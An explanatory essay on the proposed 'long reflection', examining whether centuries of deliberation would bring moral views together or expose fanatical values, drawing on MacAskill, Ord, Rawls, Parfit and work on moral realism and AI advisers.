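# Whether a long period of reflection would resolve moral disagreement and expose fanatical values

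## What the long reflection is and what it is meant to settle

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, having first made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, would spend centuries or longer working out what is of value before doing anything that later generations could not reverse. The irreversible step its proponents mainly have in mind is settling other stars. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord put the idea forward between 2018 and 2020. Both helped to found effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and the idea belongs to the members who care most about the very distant future.

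A long reflection would achieve little if billions of people argued about ethics for ten thousand years and still disagreed as much as they did at the start. It could also end worse than that, if some of them held fanatical values throughout and the others noticed too late or not at all. MacAskill and Ord have said a good deal about why humanity should reflect and for how long, but less about what kind of agreement they expect at the end.

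### How the proposal took shape

MacAskill described the long reflection in January 2018 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*). He imagined a world that had reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing and had far more technology and empirical knowledge than ours. Perhaps 10 billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, and until they finished nobody would move to the stars or try to build civilisation in one particular way. He wanted to leave as much open as possible, including the method of moral inquiry. People would commit themselves only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more intelligence, empathy, time and cooperation. He offered this as an answer to a coordination problem, because people who disagree about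 the ideal future might still all support a period for finding out what it is.

The idea came up again that September in Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, an interview about how to make artificial intelligence serve good ends. MacAskill distinguished three problems: getting a machine to do what its user wants, adding up what a whole society wants, and working out what is actually right. He proposed postponing the third, perhaps for a million years. In a passage that *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces, he warned that it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred that such systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the judgement for themselves or handed it over very gradually.

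In the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre at Oxford, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues described a period lasting "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and asked whether it would be warranted and how anyone would implement it. Although they developed the idea, they did not take agreement for granted. They also asked how likely civilisation is to converge on the correct moral theory given enough time, and how likely that theory is to differ radically from every theory yet proposed.

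In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity, with the long reflection as the second phase. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia. In the third phase, after the long reflection, humanity would achieve its potential, acting on what it had learned.

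The order matters because small risks add up. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years. Ord calculates that if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90%. A long reflection is therefore viable only if risk keeps falling or has already fallen far below any level in modern history.

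In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord guesses that humanity should spend "centuries (or more)" reflecting before it commits itself to one vision of the future. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran across several centuries and many fields while ordinary life went on. The ultimate aim is to settle which future is best, but before each bold and potentially irreversible step, people would need only enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at. MichaelA concludes that people could go on doing whatever is minor or clearly good and postpone only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. Not everyone would have to work on moral philosophy. Critics have written a good deal about whether anyone could enforce even this limited restraint.

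Ord's guiding principle for the interim is to minimise lock-in, in which some values or institutions become so entrenched that later people cannot change them. He acknowledges some tension between this principle and existential security, since a society that wants lasting protection from catastrophe has to bind its successors to some extent. He suggests making such commitments very hard to overturn but not absolute, as constitutions do. He would apply this even to extinction, requiring a large supermajority to choose it, because there is a remote possibility that people might one day judge it for the best.

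### The reasons for waiting

MacAskill's main argument starts from the history of moral error. Aristotle was morally serious, highly intelligent and in many respects ahead of his time, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good things in life without it. Kant argued for international cooperation but believed that women had no place in civil society and that races differed in moral worth. Even Bentham and Mill, whom MacAskill credits with early and correct views on women's suffrage and animals, held views on colonialism that he calls distasteful. All of them were careful thinkers who were confident in the views they got wrong. As MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris, it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to avoid such errors. He adds that moral errors last because nothing exposes them the way a collapse exposes a mistake about a bridge,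 so people can discover them only by reflecting.

This argument is stronger evidence that we are probably mistaken than that a special period of reflection would find the mistakes. Slavery lost its defenders without a planned period of reflection, and MacAskill himself claims only that ethical reflection deserves part of the credit. A sceptic could also object that we say Aristotle erred because we hold a different view, and could read the same history as change without improvement. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill replies by imagining asking what "society" wanted a few hundred years ago, when the word in practice meant white men. Anyone who thinks the answer would have been wrong, and not merely different from ours, already accepts that moral views can improve.

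The second reason for a long wait is that mistakes made in settling space may be impossible to correct. Error alone would not justify the wait, because people can often correct errors as they go. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent blog essay that supports a version of the idea, argues that if humanity had left for the stars a few hundred years ago, it might have carried slavery across the galaxy. Sixty years ago it would have carried segregation, and today it might carry factory farming. Distance makes this worse than an ordinary policy mistake, since people on Earth could hardly recall or reform settlements light years apart.

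The same essay gives an example of how much a point of theory could matter. Totalism, a leading view in population ethics, measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. Suppose that the threshold is 1 and that a civilisation fills its planets with a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 0.5. Totalism values the result at plus 500 billion, while the critical-level view values it at minus 500 billion, which is worse than leaving the planets empty. Supporters of the two theories might still agree on every fact about these minds. If the civilisation builds them everywhere before anyone settles which theory is right, the choice may be irreversible.

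### What a delay would cost

One worry is that waiting wastes some of humanity's potential. The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of any ship we could ever send. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion per year.

If the rate stays constant, the share that remains after *t* years is (1 − 1/5,000,000,000)^*t*. For periods much shorter than five billion years, the share lost is very close to *t* divided by five billion. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists proposed durations that differ by a factor of several thousand, but the loss is small for all of them.

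| Length of the period | Where the figure comes from | Loss of potential |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | one reading of Ord's "centuries" | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill, in Wiblin and Harris | 0.0002% (two millionths) |
| 50,000 years | one reading of "tens of thousands", in Greaves and colleagues | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 years | MacAskill, in the Future of Life Institute interview | 0.02% |

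Humanity would have to wait about 50 million years to lose even 1% of the future's potential value. A delay of a million years would therefore be worth it if it raised the chance of a very good future from 50% to 50.01%.

The calculation assumes that the value of the future is proportional to the resources within reach, and it gives no extra weight to people alive now. Someone who discounts the future, or who thinks the present generation has a special claim to the benefits of expansion, would put the loss from waiting higher. The calculation also leaves out the risk of existential catastrophe during the reflection, which probably adds a much larger expected loss. If that risk is more than one in five billion per year, or one in 50 million per century, it outweighs the loss from receding galaxies. A risk of one in a million per century would be extraordinarily low by present standards, but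 over a million years it would add up to about 1%, fifty times the figure in the last row of the table. How much would be lost by a long reflection therefore depends almost entirely on how secure the world is while it lasts.

The proposed lengths are also not derived from any estimate of how long moral disagreement takes to settle. MacAskill defends 10,000 years on the ground that it is almost nothing compared with the billions of years that may follow, much as a person might sensibly take some time before choosing a career. This is a reason to think humanity can spare the time. Whether 10,000 years would be enough, or 1,000 would do as well, depends on people and their values.

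### Later versions

MacAskill has since placed the long reflection inside a broader category. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), written with the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain) in view, he defines viatopia as a state in which a society is on course to reach something close to the best future, even if it does not know what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for what such a state would look like. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and heads for it, and which has a poor record because one generation's utopias have so often looked dreadful to the next. He also contrasts it with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He argues that this approach gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once.

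MacAskill describes what viatopia would contain by borrowing the idea of "primary goods" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term for things that rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that a society might have primary goods too: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society to steer, including open options, people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. The list is provisional, and it no longer requires a separate era of fixed length. In a remark quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred 2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had already doubted that reflection would be a distinct phase, suggesting that it might continue into the deep future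 and take up new questions as they arose. The condition that better arguments win out is the most demanding, because sceptics about moral progress doubt that this happens.

Another revision would shorten the reflection. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he did not mean the long reflection as an exact proposal, and a thousand-year freeze is untenable anyway. The essay instead recommends a "deep reflection", which could be short because AI, once it can do intellectual work cheaply and in great quantity, might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. By the arithmetic above, humanity has little reason to hurry for the sake of distant galaxies, but a shorter period would leave less time for something to go wrong and fewer chances for someone to stop cooperating.

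How much a compressed period of reflection could settle depends on what prevents moral agreement. If the obstacle is a shortage of arguments and analysis, a great deal of machine reasoning might stand in for centuries of reflection. But some changes of moral view may need calendar time, because people may have to live under an arrangement before they can judge it, or a generation that grew up with an idea may have to replace one that did not. The essay's general case for reflection is that more thought usually improves decisions, and that anyone who denies this should want less thought than we now give to large choices. That is a fair challenge to a critic who rejects reflection outright, but it does not show that people who think more will come to agree.

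### What it would mean to resolve a disagreement

Suppose two groups disagree about whether to fill a distant galaxy with computer-based minds that feel intense pleasure. Reflection could end this dispute in several ways that are easy to confuse.

The groups might come to agree on the facts, for instance on whether such minds would feel anything, but that would end the quarrel only if they disagreed about nothing else. They might come to agree in moral belief, so that both now think it good (or bad) to create happy minds on a vast scale. People converge when they start from different moral views and arrive at the same view, or nearly the same. The groups might also come to agree in motivation, so that they want to act on their shared belief. Agreement in belief doesn't guarantee this, since a ruler could sincerely accept that the galaxy should go to the happy minds and still keep it for himself.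 Finally, the groups might still disagree but accept a compromise that gives each part of what it wants.

MacAskill and Ord seem to want different things from this list. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, quoted in a reader's comment on MichaelA's collection, Ord sets what he calls "a very high standard". He wants a moral consensus that tracks the truth and that people would still accept in a thousand years, and he explicitly rejects a settlement that is only the point at which the parties stop fighting, given how much power each has today. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that reflection might show that some fundamental questions can't be resolved, in which case part of civilisation could pursue art and flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss. This is a much lower standard because nobody has to change their mind, but unlike Ord's consensus, it requires an assurance that each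 side will keep its word for as long as the arrangement lasts.

How much agreement to expect depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realism is the denial of that view. For an emotivist, one kind of anti-realist, calling murder wrong is like saying "yuck" to it, in MacAskill's summary, which leaves little for a long inquiry to discover. A constructivist such as Rawls thinks that moral inquiry resembles linguistics. Facts about grammar depend on speakers, yet linguists find rules in our usage that none of us could have stated, and moral philosophers might do the same for our moral judgements. An anti-realist can therefore have good reason to reflect. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of someone who thinks beauty is subjective but would still do well to think hard before trying to fill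 the universe with it. But an anti-realist has no reason to be sure that two careful people will reach the same conclusions, since their moral judgements might differ as the grammars of two speech communities do, without either being mistaken.

MacAskill, who is sympathetic to moral realism, hopes that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they did not, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. But convergence is an imperfect test. People might stay divided because some of them reason badly or do not want to know, or they might agree because they all share a bias.

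If there are no moral facts to discover, reflection is usually meant to find a person's idealised values, meaning what that person would value after knowing more and reasoning better, by some stated procedure. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill gives the example of a friend who takes heroin every morning. Buying him more heroin would satisfy his displayed preference but would hardly be a favour. Helping him requires asking what he would want on reflection. MacAskill thinks that only experiences make a life go well, so he would expect the idealised friend to want the best possible experiences, while the friend might expect his idealised self to want knowledge for its own sake. MacAskill adds that his own preferences are incomplete and probably contradictory. The choice of procedure therefore affects the answer, and people who disagree about ethics may disagree about the procedure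 for much the same reasons.

### What it would mean to expose fanatical values

Ideological fanaticism here means the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for a different problem, in which a tiny probability of enormous value can dominate an expected value calculation. A person can face that problem while being full of doubt and wishing everybody well. In MacAskill's example, if there is a one-in-a-million chance that lying is infinitely wrong, a person would have to refuse to tell a lie that would save a hundred lives.

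Aldred lists an essay on ideological fanaticism by David Althaus among the readings on how a reflective process might decay from within, so people who work on the long reflection are aware of the danger. But the hope that reflection would expose fanatical values can mean at least three things. Other people might recognise those values, seeing after long public argument that a movement's professed concern for justice is a plan to destroy its enemies. The fanatic might recognise them himself, seeing that his certainty has no support or that the enemy he hates does not exist as he imagined it. Or he might give them up.

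Each of these can happen without the others. A movement's neighbours may understand it better than its members do. A man may admit in private that he cannot defend his creed but stay loyal because his friends, his standing and his past sacrifices are all tied to it. A believer may also drift away from a cause without seeing anything wrong with it. If the worry is about who will control the future, recognition by others could be enough, provided they have the power to act on what they see. If the hope is that everyone will come to share the same values, the reflection fails unless the fanatics change too, even if it identifies all of them.

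## The case that reflection would bring moral views together

In the most hopeful outcome of a long reflection, nearly everyone comes to share the same values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivating), meaning that most people with power reach the right moral view and act on it. They think this is unlikely, but a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts disagreed. These commenters thought that under good conditions, even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and wanting to bring it about.

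One can expect a good deal of convergence without going that far. The most modest reason to expect it is that people who argue about morality are often disagreeing about something else.

### Facts, errors and what they leave

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of euthanasia, where two people may disagree about the law only because they expect different consequences from it. An opponent may believe that frail patients would come under pressure from relatives, that good palliative care would prevent most requests to die, or that a law written for the dying would soon extend to people who are merely unhappy. A supporter may believe none of this. These are predictions, and if enough countries tried different laws and kept honest records for a century, the records would show who was right.

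Other parts of the disagreement rest on inconsistencies that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Suppose an opponent of euthanasia says that a doctor must never do anything he knows will lead to a patient's death, but accepts that a doctor may switch off a ventilator when the patient asks. These views contradict each other, so he could either drop his objection to euthanasia or restate it as an objection to aiming at a death rather than foreseeing one. A supporter who says that people may do whatever they like with their own lives, but who would stop a heartbroken twenty-year-old from jumping off a bridge, has a similar inconsistency to resolve.

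If both of them had perfect information, they might know that 1,000 people a year die under the law, that 990 of them freely and steadily wanted to, and that 10 gave in to pressure. (The numbers are invented.) The supporter thinks the relief of the 990 justifies the law, terrible as the ten deaths are. The opponent may think that no law should provide relief to some people by sacrificing the lives of others, or that all 1,000 deaths were wrong because a person's life is not his to dispose of. Neither is missing a fact or contradicting himself. Better information would probably have led many other people to change sides, but it cannot settle what these two still disagree about.

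Moral realists also attribute disagreement to other causes that reflection might remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic thought among them. Self-interest would help explain why ethics is more contentious than chemistry, since moral conclusions are more likely than chemical ones to require people to change how they live.

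Philosophers call a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even under the best conditions for inquiry. Nobody has a good estimate of how common such disagreements are. One possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who attributed the higher rate of some kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. They suggested that settlers had brought this culture from herding regions in places such as Scotland, where a man known to retaliate was less likely to lose his cattle. John Doris and colleagues tentatively argue that Northerners and Southerners could agree on all the relevant facts and still disagree about what an insult permits. A moral realist can reply that few people on either side have examined their views about honour systematically, so the disagreement may not survive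 reflection.

### What people already agree on

Optimists can also point out that most people, whatever their religion or politics, value health, wealth and control over their own lives. If people disagree mainly about how to get these goods, better information alone might bring their views close to convergence.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on them may still want very different things in the end. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, and preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. Both want hospitals now, because a sick person usually has less pleasure and gets less of what he wants, and because neither group can yet remake minds to fit its ideal. If they had that technology, the hedonist's ideal life might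 come to resemble an unvarying state of bliss in which the person hardly wants anything, and a preference theorist could regard such a life as nearly worthless.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure. Polygamy had been one of the Mormon Church's defining practices, but in 1890, after heavy pressure from the United States government to give it up, the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and there is no reason to think they are pretending. Pressure can change what people sincerely believe, so existing agreement is a poor guide to what they would think if they reflected freely.

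MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two walkers who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If each walker takes *n* steps of one metre in independent random directions, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between them is √(2*n*) metres, which is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. If both walkers also move a tenth of the way towards the same landmark before each step, the typical distance instead settles at a little over 3 metres. More reflection therefore brings people together only if something draws them in the same direction, and the optimist has to say what that is.

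### Reflective equilibrium

A good method of reflection might bring moral views together. John Rawls described the best-known one, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, the moral judgements she makes calmly and confidently, knowing the facts and having nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. A promising principle will fit most of the judgements but clash with a few, and at each clash she has to amend or give up either the judgement or the principle. She goes back and forth until the two fit together. In the more ambitious version, wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival moral theories, the best arguments for them, and evidence from history and the sciences about where her judgements came from. She may have to revise any of her judgements, however sure of it she was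 at the start.

A man brought up in a culture of honour might start with the judgement that he may strike someone who insults his family. He considers the principle that people may use force to defend their good name, but it would allow a landlord to beat a tenant who mocks him, which he thinks outrageous. Limiting the principle to insults between equals would save his first judgement, but the limit looks arbitrary. He then learns that the custom may have made sense for herders, because those who seemed weak could lose their cattle and their living. Since he has no herd, he may conclude that he has inherited a rule without the reason for it. He would then have changed his view substantially without anyone bullying him or appealing to values he did not hold.

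Another man could follow the same steps and reach a different conclusion. He might find that he cares about honour for its own sake, give up his sympathy for the tenant, and end with beliefs that fit together just as well. The method requires only that a person's own judgements and principles fit one another, and Rawls declined to assume that two people who used it fully would arrive at the same principles. According to *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, realists should not blame moral disagreement on people's failure to use reflective equilibrium, because the method probably does not produce convergence. Convergence only under idealised conditions would not help realists who want to say that we can know moral truths in our actual conditions.

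Moral philosophers have used something like this method for decades, yet they still disagree. Utilitarians and Kantians dispute what makes an act right, and egalitarians and libertarians dispute what justice requires. A realist can answer that some of them have used the method badly, but descriptions of it are vague, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it is hard to tell who has used it well.

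### Parfit's mountain

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit took disagreement among philosophers more seriously than most realists do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he was hopeful because non-religious ethics was still very young. In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to show that much of the agreement already existed. He described Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists, who regard one another as rivals, as climbing the same mountain on different sides.

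Parfit's argument starts from what he takes to be the best version of Kant's ethics, which tells us to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. What people can rationally will depends on their reasons. Everyone has strong reasons to want things to go as well as possible from an impartial point of view, and Parfit holds that reasons of self-interest or love are never strong enough to make it irrational to choose that outcome. So everyone could rationally will the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, and he argues that there are no others they could all rationally will. Rule consequentialists recommend these same principles. They are probably also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the contractualist T. M. Scanlon's test. Parfit combined the three tests into a "Triple Theory", which says that an act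 is wrong if and only if a principle that passes all three forbids it.

Parfit also claimed, more broadly, that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and reflected on them carefully, and were free of distorting influences. He accepted that deep disagreement among such people would make it hard to maintain that we can recognise moral truths at all.

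The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Parfit's *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* makes the strong objection that Parfit relies on assumptions about reasons and rationality that Kantians reject. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian whom Parfit admired, had instead tried to show that his opponents' own principles led to utilitarianism. Parfit revises the Kantians' theory by standards they do not accept and then shows that the revised theory agrees with rule consequentialism, so a Kantian who rejects the revisions disagrees as much as before.

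Parfit's treatment of his critics also weakens his claim about ideal conditions. The reviewer reports that Parfit thought Bernard Williams lacked the concept of a reason and Christine Korsgaard lacked normative concepts altogether. Since the claim covers only people who use the same concepts, Parfit could discount disagreement from both. The more opponents he excludes this way, the easier it is for the claim to be true and the less it tells us about what actual people would come to believe.

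Even if the convergence argument succeeds, it leaves open many of the questions a long reflection is supposed to settle. People who accept the Triple Theory agree on what makes an act wrong, but the theory refers to principles that would make things go best, and they may still disagree about what is best. The two groups that disagree about the galaxy of blissful computer-based minds could both accept the Triple Theory and be no closer to agreement.

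### Two centuries of moral change

Public moral views have changed greatly over the past two centuries, mostly in the same direction. Slavery, colonial conquest and the exclusion of women from voting all had respectable defenders in 1800 and have few today. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) examines several philosophers who find this trend encouraging. Michael Huemer observes that it extends to almost every country and has been speeding up. David Brink points out that people who change their minds about such practices after informed reflection nearly always go from approving of them to disapproving. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, people tend to care less about tradition and more about self-expression as their countries industrialise and then turn to knowledge-based work.

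In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on many of these issues have improved, but they doubt that the trend will continue by itself. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead if Germany had won the Second World War or industry had begun in China. Industrial economies may reward societies that treat people as free and equal, but that reward could disappear once machines do the work. Or countries may have grown more alike because they wanted to trade and avoid war. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further progress in a very different world.

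The record is also more mixed than the usual examples suggest. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and farmers now use it to raise more than 70 billion land animals for slaughter each year. A total utilitarian, who thinks it good to create additional happy people, might regret that American women stopped having four children each in the late nineteenth century. If they had continued, more than a billion people would live in the United States today.

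An optimist can answer part of this. British pressure helps to explain why many other countries abandoned slave trading, but it does not explain why Britain turned against a trade from which it had profited. Moral argument plausibly played a part. But past reforms also owed a great deal to people who campaigned on their own behalf through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot do this, and engineers might design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain about it. If moral progress has depended on victims who could object, it may not extend to some of the questions that matter most for the distant future.

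### Superintelligent advisers

Very capable AI could argue on behalf of those who cannot speak for themselves, and it might also make up for people's weakness at philosophy. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. Each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Such AI advisers would be well suited to correcting factual and logical mistakes in a dispute like the one over euthanasia.

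A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* warns about long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against experience. Any step may be wrong, so a serious mistake becomes more likely as the chain gets longer. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of being free of error. Separate advisers could catch many errors by comparing their results, but they would catch fewer if they had similar training and tended to make the same mistakes.

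MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried that people will not want the advice, even if it is good. They distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to help the poor and believes this is best, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Another wants to do whatever is best and would change course. Only someone with the second motivation, which philosophers call *de dicto*, has much use for an adviser who might overturn her values. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. People might likewise tell AI to reason from environmentalism or a particular scripture and never to question that starting point.

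The essay's example is buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, and would want to spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people today would mostly find open-ended moral reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see the person they would become as alien and undesirable. An adviser could try to explain the arguments, but that might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

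This last comparison is a stronger objection to a short reflection than to a long one. Nobody could have persuaded the priest in an afternoon, but 4,500 years later many people in the same region understand online privacy. MacAskill's original proposal allowed 10,000 years.

Wealth might also make people more willing to act on moral advice. Once a person has everything he wants for himself, even a weak wish to do good could determine how he spends the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force but note that the behavior of today's billionaires provides little support for it. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, since a person who collects galaxies could always want more.

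### What agreement would show about moral truth

MacAskill has said that a failure to converge would make him more suspicious of moral realism. The long reflection would therefore be a kind of test of that view. The reasoning is that if there are moral facts and people can discover them, careful people should eventually agree about them, as scientists tend to do about nature. A realist could avoid the test by saying that people can't discover moral facts, but few realists want to say that, because facts nobody can know would be useless.

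Some realists think history already offers evidence that moral views converge on the truth. Huemer holds that the simplest explanation of the triumph of liberalism is that liberalism is correct, and that slavery ended because it was unjust. Hassan replies that people may converge for reasons unrelated to truth. In an experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room saw a spot of light appear to move, and their estimates of the movement converged once they had to report them to a group. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule could escape a special tax by converting, and the Scandinavian nobility had political and economic reasons to become Christian. Later generations absorbed such norms and sincerely believed in them. To use moral agreement as evidence for moral facts, a realist would have to show that people reached it by argument, and for good reasons. Hassan limits this claim to ordinary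 opinion and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be stronger evidence.

Huemer also says that anti-realists who treat disagreement as evidence against moral facts must treat agreement as evidence for them. He is right, but the two kinds of evidence can differ greatly in strength. Suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance. She thinks convergence is 95% likely if there are moral facts, and still 80% likely if there are none, because people share a biology and put pressure on one another to conform. If people do converge, her confidence in realism should rise to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, and if they do not, it should fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If she had thought convergence only 20% likely without moral facts, seeing it happen would have raised her confidence to about 83%.

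A long reflection would test moral realism better if people had little reason to agree apart from the arguments. In the interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill makes his remark about convergence while imagining that humanity divides the universe into ten billion shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies per person, and lets people trade. People who already owned their shares would have less to lose by holding an unpopular view than people in a single worldwide debate, where good arguments and fashions would both spread quickly. They would still share human nature, which could lead them to agree regardless of the arguments. Agreement that included aliens, or AI systems with very different origins, would be stronger evidence for realism, though an AI that had learned its ethics from human writing would add little.

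A partial failure to converge need not refute realism either. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realism is the claim that there are some objective moral truths, which does not imply that every moral question has an objective answer. Parfit likewise allowed in 1984 that one part of ethics might be objective even if people never agreed about the rest. Participants in a long reflection might all conclude that cruelty is wrong but never agree on how to compare a few rich and varied lives with a great many blissful ones. They would then have to judge whether that comparison has no objective answer or whether they had not yet found it, and 10,000 years of disagreement would be compatible with both.

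## The case that disagreement would outlast reflection

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that any amount of reflection would bring most people to the right moral view, and their main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. In the Forethought essay they conclude that WAM-convergence is far from guaranteed if moral realism is true, and less likely still if it is false. The argument has roughly these steps:

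1. A near-best future is a narrow target. A civilisation that gets one important question of value wrong may lose most of what it could have achieved.
2. For most people to aim at such a future, they would therefore have to agree almost exactly about what is best, and want it because it is best.
3. Either some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, or none are.
4. If some are, the correct view is probably far from what people now want, and most people would find it weird or even alien.
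5. People who came to believe such a view might not act on it, and people who expected it to change their motives might avoid learning it.
6. If no moral claims are true in this way, the best standard available to each person is what he would value after reflecting in the way he prefers.
7. People start from different values and prefer different ways of reflecting, and nothing draws them all to one answer.
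8. So WAM-convergence is unlikely on either view.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the target is narrow. The earlier example of a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 0.5, shows how this could be true, because that civilisation is either very good or worse than nothing depending on a single threshold in population ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups that each list the improvements they want, in order of priority. Both lists begin with improvements like eliminating curable diseases and extreme poverty, and they may match for a very long way, but eventually one group's best future rules out the other's. Someone who thinks that any rich, free and peaceful civilisation would be about as good as possible can accept the rest of the argument without much worry, because much rougher agreement would be enough to reach such a civilisation.

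MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people are more likely to come to agree about morality if there are moral facts, but they doubt that people would act on what they found. There is no particular reason for a moral truth that does not depend on human preferences to match them, so acting on it might mean doing things that hardly anyone wants to do. Internalists about moral judgement think that sincerely believing an act to be wrong brings some motivation not to do it, which gives a person who likes his present life a reason to avoid learning that it is wrong to live that way. Externalists think he could accept the belief and have no motivation to change. Charity may offer an example of each. Some people would rather not hear how much they ought to give, and others agree that they ought to give but keep the money.

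Over thousands of years, avoiding unwelcome truths seems a less serious problem than failing to act. To avoid such a truth, a person has to suspect what it is, and nearly everyone else with power has to avoid it too, including children who grow up after somebody has published it. But people can fail to act indefinitely without hiding anything from themselves.

Among anti-realist views, MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another exactly when you prefer it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that everybody else comes to share your present preferences, which is hopeless, if only because each person cares more about their own hunger than about a stranger's. A more careful subjectivist appeals instead to idealised values, the ones a person would hold after ideal reflection. If there were one objectively correct way to idealise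 a person's values, people might still converge. But someone who became a subjectivist because they doubt that there are objective moral facts has the same reason to doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect.

### Free parameters

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "free parameters" for questions on which they see no reason for different people to agree. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. They now agree on a great deal, but they still have to decide how to fill a galaxy.

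Two utilitarians still have to decide what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain (or other physical structure) produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Even if both think that the right computation is enough to produce experience, they would have to choose among the vast range of experiences that computers could support, including some that nobody has ever had and some that a person could not have while remaining the same person. One utilitarian might decide that the best experience is a kind of serenity, and the other that it is a kind of exhilaration. If each thinks the other's favourite is worth a tenth as much for the same energy, each would consider a galaxy devoted to the other's favourite nine-tenths wasted.

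A realist could say that one of the utilitarians is mistaken about how good these experiences are. For a subjectivist, nothing in the experiences determines which of them is right, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the hope of agreement to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. That comparison probably understates what people share. Human nervous systems are much alike, and nearly everyone would rather have an itch than a burn. But this shared background covers experiences that humans have had, and the utilitarians are choosing among new ones.

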